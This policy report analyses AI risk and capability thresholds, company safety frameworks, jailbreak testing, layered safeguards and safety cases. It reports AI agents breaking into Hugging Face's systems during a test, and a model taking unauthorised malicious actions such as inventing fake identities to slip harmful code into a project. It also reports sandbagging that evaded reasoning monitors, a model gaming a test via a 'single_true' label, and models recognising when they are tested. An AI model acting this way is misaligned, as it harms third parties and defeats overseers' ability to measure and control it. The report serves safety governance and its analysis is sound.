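The method is appealing because it can start from expert opinion and take in real data as they arrive. This is necessary for cyber risk because, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes, data on rare and costly attacks are scarce. Many organisations do not publish details of their breaches, and attackers do not report their attempts.

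Jackson and colleagues used phishing as their case study and gathered evidence on both attack and defence. In one experiment, an automated AI system researched its targets and emailed them, and 54% clicked on its links. This was about the same as for emails written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, though it is unclear from these totals how much of the rise was due to AI. In a test of defence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

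Jackson and colleagues produced a method and a sample diagram, but no risk estimate. The diagram links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. They acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. Developers need this step most, since they have plenty of test scores but few probabilities. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the networks simplify heavily, need regular upkeep and can inherit bias from security companies, which have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats. There is also no set of past AI catastrophes to check the results against. A network makes a developer's assumptions easier to see and dispute, but the threshold comparison is only as reliable as the guesses used to build the network.

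### The choice of baseline

In the worked example, the developer limited marginal risk, the 0.008 attacks a year that its model would add. It could instead have limited absolute risk, the full 0.01 attacks a year, including the 0.002 that would happen anyway. For dangers that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally favour marginal risk, and the draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute use it too. An absolute limit would make a developer responsible for attacks in which its model played no part. For an entirely new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so the two measures are the same.

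Koessler and colleagues add that a marginal limit should be a number of additional events or deaths rather than a percentage increase. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

Choosing what to compare the new model with is harder. The baseline could be a world without AI, a world with the models already on the market, or one that also includes the models rivals are about to release. Koessler and colleagues worry about the last option because every company could then justify behaving recklessly by saying it expects the others to.

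Comparing each model with the last release has a similar problem. Suppose the limit is again 0.001 added attacks a year, and each new model adds 0.0009 to the previous total. Every release passes, but after ten releases, whether from one company or ten, the total has risen from 0.002 attacks a year to 0.011. If the baseline had stayed fixed at the world without AI, the second release would have failed because the combined increase would have been 0.0018. Jackson and colleagues found that most safety frameworks compare new models with existing AI, and they warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

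If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that attackers would have had the other model anyway. Each release then has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together may have added 0.008 attacks a year.

A moving baseline still has a legitimate use. If a comparable open-weight model is already public, withholding a hosted model from customers gives up its benefits while preventing little harm. Developers should therefore calculate both figures. The increase over what is already available measures the effect of a developer's own decision, while the increase over a fixed date measures how much total risk has risen. Keeping total risk within a limit would take a regulator or an agreement between developers, because no single company can do it alone.

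### Should the number decide?

Koessler and colleagues think developers should set risk thresholds but should not yet let them determine whether a release goes ahead. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk estimate would be one consideration among several. The US nuclear regulator offers a partial precedent, since it uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

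Their main reason is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They also fear that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates, which is easy to do when a calculation has so many uncertain inputs. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave NIST the same advice in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*. They also worked at GovAI, though they were not speaking for it. The two documents share two authors, so the second is not independent support for the first.

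Others share the concern about measurement. Abbate and Lekas list the limits of measurement science first among the concerns that SIIA, an industry association, raised in its response to the same draft. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus."

MIRI asked NIST to recommend specific numerical risk thresholds and said that qualified third parties should ideally set or approve them. The Center for AI Policy asked that companies at least decide which levels of risk are unacceptable before they measure risk. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds, which is compatible with either position.

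The two camps partly agree. MIRI concedes that no good method exists for telling whether a model has crossed a probabilistic threshold. Koessler and colleagues accept that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They differ over what to do when the risk estimate is poor. Koessler and colleagues would turn to capability thresholds. MIRI would demand an independently assessed safety case for the most severe risks, and says that great uncertainty may itself be a reason not to release a powerful model widely.

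Tenfold errors, like the gap between the human and simulated experts, support the objection to a simple pass mark. In the worked example, the added risk of a general release could be from 0.0008 to 0.08 attacks a year. The model would pass without safeguards at the low end, but at the high end they would have to remove 98.75% of the added risk. An honest developer could reach either result, so a dishonest one could choose whichever it preferred.

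Even with these errors, a rough estimate can be enough to make a decision when the result is far from the limit. The limited release in the example would add between 0.000008 and 0.0008 attacks a year, which is within the limit even if the estimate is ten times too low. Phased releases often involve differences that large, because moving from a few vetted partners to the general public can multiply the number of potential attackers many times over.

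Capability thresholds do not remove the uncertainty either, because someone still has to judge how capable a model can become before the risk is too high, and that judgement depends on the same uncertain estimates. Their advantage is that a company can set them before it has a finished model it wants to sell. But Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the benefits are large or it has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company under commercial pressure could almost always claim that one of these conditions applies.

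A better rule would make the limit binding but apply it to the top of the plausible range rather than to the best guess. In the example, the general release would then need safeguards that remove 98.75% of the added risk instead of 87.5%, while the limited release could go ahead. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as MIRI wants, and does not require precise estimates, which, as Koessler and colleagues rightly point out, nobody has. The rule would delay some safe models. It would also reward companies for overstating the certainty of their estimates, so outsiders would have to check the range.

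Koessler and colleagues suggest two measures to help enforce a threshold. One is to have different assessors estimate different steps of the attack, so that no single person can steer the total towards a convenient answer. The other is to require a company that exceeds its threshold to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

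## Capability thresholds that tests can check

Most companies tie their release decisions to capability thresholds because they can test capability more reliably than risk. Capability works as a stand-in for risk only while everything else, such as the number of would-be attackers, stays roughly constant.

### From a threat to a score

To make a threat testable, a developer describes a scenario, decides which ability would make it much more likely, builds a test of that ability and picks the score that triggers action. OpenAI's work on biology is a good example. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released in September, documents this work.

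A model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls "High" if it could give meaningful help to someone without specialist training who is trying to make a known pathogen. OpenAI supposes that such novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment went wrong, so it asks the model troubleshooting questions and compares its score with those of human experts. On three of the four tests, the trigger is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the trigger is a consensus score among experts.

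| Test | Score that triggers action | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted, Astra passed the trigger on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High to be cautious. The weakest part of this reasoning is the inference from test answers to laboratory work. A model that answers questions like a good virologist may still be unable to coach a novice through months of practical work, and OpenAI accepts that further studies of people working in laboratories could change its conclusion.

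Astra passes the trigger on the tacit-knowledge test only if its score is adjusted for refusals. Its raw score is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60, which is below the trigger. OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which raised the total to 54. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra passes the trigger under either method.

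### How the frameworks compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with their own thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, instead describes the kind of thresholds companies should write.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
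|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the levels | High and Critical | Capability thresholds | Critical capability levels | Systemic risk tiers |
| Domains | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control |
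| Example of wording | Meaningful help for a novice making a known biological or chemical threat | Significant help with such weapons for people with basic technical training | Enough help for actors with few or moderate resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Each company writes its own, in measurable terms |
| What crossing a level triggers | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | An argument about overall risk in a regular report | Tighter security, and a safety case before outside release | No release if the risk, with a safety margin, is unacceptable |

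OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to such harm, while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets different requirements for the two levels, and the requirements at High also depend on the domain. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High in biology needs both security controls and safeguards against misuse, but one that reaches High in self-improvement needs only security controls. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

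Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold. Whether a model adds to the expected harm at a severe scale depends on the attackers as well as the model, so no test score can determine this. DeepMind therefore runs early-warning tests with lower "alert thresholds" and starts preparing its response when a model reaches one.

Under the EU code, a company must define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, which stops it from listing only levels it has already dealt with. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. The code goes further than NIST's framework, which requires no tiers, but a company still chooses where each tier begins. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The document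 lists NIST's framework among its influences.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It still used the High and Critical levels when it assessed its GPT-6.2 models in November, and the rewrite does not appear to have come out by early December.

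### How OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical in any domain. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, with no human involved, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

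In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced the finding on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for a firm answer, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acted as an agent, including training and testing. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

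Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test with 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort setting. OpenAI advertised this result on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, but warned in the system card that the score might be inflated. The vulnerabilities were public, so the model could have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different one from 2024 and succeeded with that.

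OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control of the target program much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two unreported vulnerabilities. These results are much better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have recalled the vulnerabilities from its training data. But both versions of the test cover only V8, and the Critical threshold refers to many systems.

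The expert assessments came closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to break in. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

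An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Test conditions may partly explain the difference from OpenAI's result, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and run up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet.

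Whether Astra met the threshold depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which was reasonable given Astra's performance against an official browser release. A company that wanted to avoid classifying the model as Critical could have reached the opposite conclusion under the same wording by citing Irregular's result and arguing that one browser and one operating system are not many.

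Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards. The company judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. It limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Setting the trigger and keeping it useful

A trigger should sit below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because tests are imprecise and models improve between them. If a score of 60% would indicate danger, the test can be wrong by five points, and scores have risen by up to ten points between tests, a developer should act at 45%. DeepMind's alert thresholds and the EU's safety margin both serve this purpose. In 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, which gave the company time to prepare safeguards.

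The test also has to cover the model at its strongest. A determined attacker may get around a model's refusals, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained without refusals. They should also give it the tools and software an attacker could use, and turn off any classifiers. The helpful-only version does not always score higher. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses would enter, the helpful-only model scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, but on a test about changes to a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35. OpenAI sensibly reported the higher result on the protein test. The triggers were 0.75 and 0.60 respectively, so Astra was well short of Critical on both tests.

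Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on tests, the model could do so undetected by the software that monitors its written reasoning. This does not show that Astra sandbagged on its own initiative. Because tests can miss capabilities in both ways, developers should treat a low score as weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

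If tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer should act as though it has. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, and Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. This rule will place unnecessary restrictions on some harmless models, but the opposite rule would be worse, since a company could avoid its own safeguards by testing badly.

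Developers need to test again after every substantial upgrade. In September, Astra solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. That was below the trigger for High in AI self-improvement, a level that AI Lab Watch describes as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer. Eleven weeks later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High, according to passages of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz also notes that the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. By mid-November the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had also met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which only OpenAI's strongest model had reached in September.

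At this pace, tests quickly stop being useful, because once every new model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. OpenAI has retired the two cyber tests it had used for identifying High models, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. It also dropped a test in which the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide how many of the five would bind, but some versions of the model inferred from a label containing "single_true" that only one would.

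A company that introduces a new test must also set a new trigger, and could make its standard easier to meet without announcing a change. In the Astra assessment, OpenAI introduced three tests of advanced biological design, using unpublished laboratory data that the model could not have seen. The company admits that setting the triggers was difficult and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It published results for the old tests one last time next to the new ones, so readers could see that Astra was below the trigger on both sets. Every developer that replaces a test should publish both sets of results in this way.

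### Why Anthropic moved away from if-then thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, Anthropic would have certain safeguards in place, and it would pause training more powerful models until it had them. Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then published frameworks with a similar structure.

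Version 3.0, which Anthropic announced on 24 February 2026, largely abandons that structure. The company explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic supported, also gave an ambiguous result. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

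Anthropic also gave a practical reason, which was that its old policy would eventually have required safeguards that one company may be unable to build. RAND had concluded that the highest standard of security for model weights could not yet be met, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes a risk report on all its models every three to six months. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than the last, Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the previous report.

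Critics objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. Billy Perrigo's *Time* article *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company had given up its commitment not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Perrigo that without clear thresholds the danger could grow slowly, without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

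Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, defended it in a personal post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had openly said it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In his view, some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and regular reports with outside review would do more good.

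Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed revisions, but the exceptions used to be much narrower. In 2023 Anthropic expected to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It added the broader exception for competitors in 2024. People who relied on the original version have good reason to feel let down.

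OpenAI's biology results confirm that ambiguity is a real problem, but it is a better reason to lower the trigger than to have none. Anthropic had already found a workable answer with Claude Opus 4, when it applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. That approach is harder to follow when the next step is a pause in training rather than a better classifier, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. This competitive pressure is a stronger argument for version 3.0 than the difficulty of measurement.

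Anthropic's most cautious release decision of 2026, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, rested on judgement rather than a threshold. The company stated in the model's system card that its scaling policy did not require the decision. Cyberattack was not among the policy's main threat categories, so a developer that followed only the written thresholds could have sold the model to everyone. Outsiders cannot count on the same judgement next time, because nothing in the policy would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model.

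### An outside assessment of the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which led work on the cyber risk model by Murray and colleagues, graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process.

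The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly every company failed to quantify the risk it would tolerate, to state which capabilities would make it pause development, and to search systematically for risks that nobody had yet listed.

The low scores partly reflect the researchers' standards. SaferAI favours numerical risk estimates, so a company could lose marks for following Koessler and colleagues' advice not to let such estimates decide a release. The researchers also graded companies' documents, not their conduct. In 2025, OpenAI's framework contained no detailed plan for a Critical model, but the company did pause work when it had such a model. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because a developer can name a capability that would make it stop even if it can't estimate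 the risk precisely. Two months after the assessment, Anthropic weakened its existing commitment to pause.

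## Deciding whether safeguards are good enough

Once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must decide whether safeguards keep the remaining risk within the risk threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

A number is better only if it measures the right thing. In the worked example with 20 attempts a year, safeguards had to remove 87.5% of the attacks that a general release would add. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, but that doesn't show that its safeguards would meet this threshold, because the tests measure refused prompts rather than prevented attacks. Most of the work at this gate is estimating how many real attacks the safeguards would prevent, given the test results.

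### Two routes to harm

A model can contribute to a disaster if someone misuses it or if it takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI wanted Astra's safeguards to stop attackers from using the model against hardened systems, and to detect and contain the model quickly if it did damage on its own.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No malicious customer was involved, so checking customers' identities would not have helped. Choosing trustworthy partners also does little against this kind of harm, because a model can take unauthorised actions while only the developer's own staff are using it. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra for such actions both inside the company and among customers.

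The two routes also need separate tests, because a model that refuses every malicious request could still break into a system while carrying out a legitimate one.

### The layers and how to measure them

Developers rely on several safeguards at once, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model turn down dangerous requests | Share of attacks that succeed, for known and for new jailbreaks |
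| Misuse classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | Missed attacks and false alarms |
| Account checks | Make it hard to sign up under a false name or return after a ban | Time and money an expert needs to get a new account |
| Monitoring | Picks up misuse spread over many conversations, and unauthorised actions by the model | Share of planted or replayed incidents it catches, and how fast |
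| Response | Fixes the weakness, bans the user or stops the model | Time from the first sign of trouble to a working fix |

Known jailbreaks are the easiest test to pass, since the developer may have trained the model against them. OpenAI still reruns those from earlier rounds, because a new model can reintroduce an old weakness. OpenAI used other AI models as attackers to produce its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and half the prompts came from an attacker not used in training. It also runs attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes that test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would do.

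A useful measure of all the safeguard layers together is how many hours skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a simple recipe that makes the model answer almost any dangerous question. A universal jailbreak is much worse than a trick that works once, because whoever finds it can publish it.

Monitoring is harder to test because real incidents are rare. OpenAI tested one new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. Replays are a sensible start, but they test only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already noticed.

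### What the tests of Astra found

Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without classifiers or account checks, so the figure measures only one layer of the safeguards. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage, because the attackers that wrote OpenAI's fixed set of prompts were instructed to jailbreak earlier models, and OpenAI expected those models to do worse on it.

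To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym and added decoys, which were nearby systems that also held an answer but were outside the task. Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems and so had a strong incentive to. OpenAI switched off its cyber safeguards for this test, so the result reflects the model's own behaviour. The company announced the refusal and decoy percentages without the number of tests behind them, which matters especially for Astra's zero because a small number of tests could miss rare attacks.

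OpenAI cautions that the decoy test covers only two planted services. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a different situation and got less reassuring results, which OpenAI included in the system card. The institute gave Astra simulated cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as inventing fake identities to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

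Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. On this evidence, Astra is safer than its predecessor in many situations, but OpenAI's percentages do not show how much risk remains.

### What the layers add up to

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If a classifier then stopped 90% of those, 0.85% of the requests would get through (8.5% × 10%), or about one in 118.

This calculation assumes that the classifier works as well on requests that got past the model as on any others. It may not, since an attack disguised as a routine software test could get past both. If shared weaknesses cut the classifier's success rate to 50%, the share of requests that get through rises fivefold to 4.25%.

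OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces suggest that a second layer of safeguards can add little protection to the first. The company measured how often its models caused harm, such as leaking data or making unauthorised payments, with and without an instruction to ask the user before risky steps. The instruction cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's better training had presumably already removed most of the failures that the instruction could prevent. A developer should therefore test each layer on attacks that have got past the others, rather than multiply failure rates from separate tests.

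Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each try independently has a 0.85% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9915^100, or about 57%. At 4.25% per try, it is about 99%.

Bans lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of tries. Suppose the classifier checks only requests that the model is willing to answer, 90% of the dangerous ones set off an alarm, and the developer bans an account at its third alarm. The attacker then has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer before the ban, however many requests the account sends. With the weaker classifier, the chance is 87.5%. Bans help much less if attackers can easily open new accounts. Someone with five accounts has a 79% chance even against the stronger classifier.

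None of these rates measures a real attacker's chance of success. An average failure rate of 8.5% could mean that every prompt works about one time in 12, or that 8.5% of prompts always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt is pointless, but someone with a working prompt can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. Attackers also adapt, share and buy prompts, which can make a test-set rate too optimistic. The rate can also be too pessimistic, because an attack usually takes more than one dangerous answer and many people give up.

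Two identical percentages can also measure different things. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, reported 8.5% for Astra too, but its figure was the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would hijack the model through instructions hidden in material it was working with, such as a web page.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case uses this kind of evidence to support a conclusion about risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the simplest version, the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause the harm. Once a model is as capable in cybersecurity as Astra, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards are good enough.

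*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. It covers novices (individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who want to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. States and well-funded groups would need a separate argument.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps someone would take to cause the harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten the assistant to fulfill after a given number of hours. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. The testers earn large sums for success and own no shares in the company, so they have no financial reason to hold back.

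Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer tests bans separately. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds hours to their score. A different team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to try.

The result is an estimate of how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. To turn it into a risk, the developer uses a version of the earlier formula for expected yearly harm in which the chance of success depends on time:

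R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are prepared to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The added risk is again R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without any assistant.

In the formula, safeguards slow attackers down. If a novice would need three months to reach a certain chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and another three to get around the safeguards, reaching the same chance with the safeguards in place would take six months. The table applies this to the earlier example of 20 attempts a year, using illustrative numbers and assuming that evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work.

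| How long the attacker persists | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with an unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 6 months | 20% | 0.05% | 0.175% | 0.05% |
| **Successful attacks a year** | | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0026 |

The safeguarded model adds 0.0006 attacks a year, which is within the limit of 0.001. Although every safeguard in this example can be beaten, doubling the work for attackers removes 92.5% of the added risk because most of them lose patience and give up.

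Clymer and colleagues' model rests on six assumptions:

- Novices cannot cause large-scale harm by this route in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, as in the earlier example, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others. This fails if one attacker shares a jailbreak with the rest.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
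- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. In practice, they might look elsewhere for whatever the safeguards protect best.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by assuming more attempts than it expects. The argument also requires that the test requests are representative, that the testers are more competent than the average novice, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The last condition is becoming harder to defend as models get better at recognising tests.

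The safety case continues after release because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. The developer keeps paying testers to find weaknesses, retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it discovers, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to correct the problem, by restricting access if necessary.

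Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed a long time to complete an attack. The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak would not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

Astra's attack on the hardened browser took less than two days to build, so a month would be far too long for cyberattacks like it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is difficult to justify where a few requests can do serious damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. Their method therefore suits slow projects, such as making a biological weapon, better than cyberattacks.

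Clymer and colleagues also call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so a developer whose result is close to the threshold should not rely on it. Current practice is less developed than even this example. In September 2026 OpenAI described safety cases for training its models as an aspiration, and doubted that they could easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A developer can still use a safety case to list its claims and the evidence for each, which would let an outsider find the weakest claim.

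### The cost of blocking legitimate users

A developer could prevent almost all misuse by blocking nearly everything, but that would block legitimate work too. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected this to happen more at launch than it ultimately wanted, but did not estimate how often in the announcement.

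Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are dangerous. A stricter classifier that catches 99 dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the others will stop about 45,000 more harmless requests to catch nine more dangerous ones. That could be worthwhile if the nine might help someone make a biological weapon, but may not be if they concern a minor software bug.

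False alarms fall mainly on people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security engineers and virologists. An engineer who sends 200 harmless requests a month, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, has about an 8% chance of triggering at least three alarms that month and losing the account under the three-alarm rule above. Blocking security engineers also leaves vulnerabilities open for longer. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer suspends and warns users before banning them, which gives honest users a chance to object.

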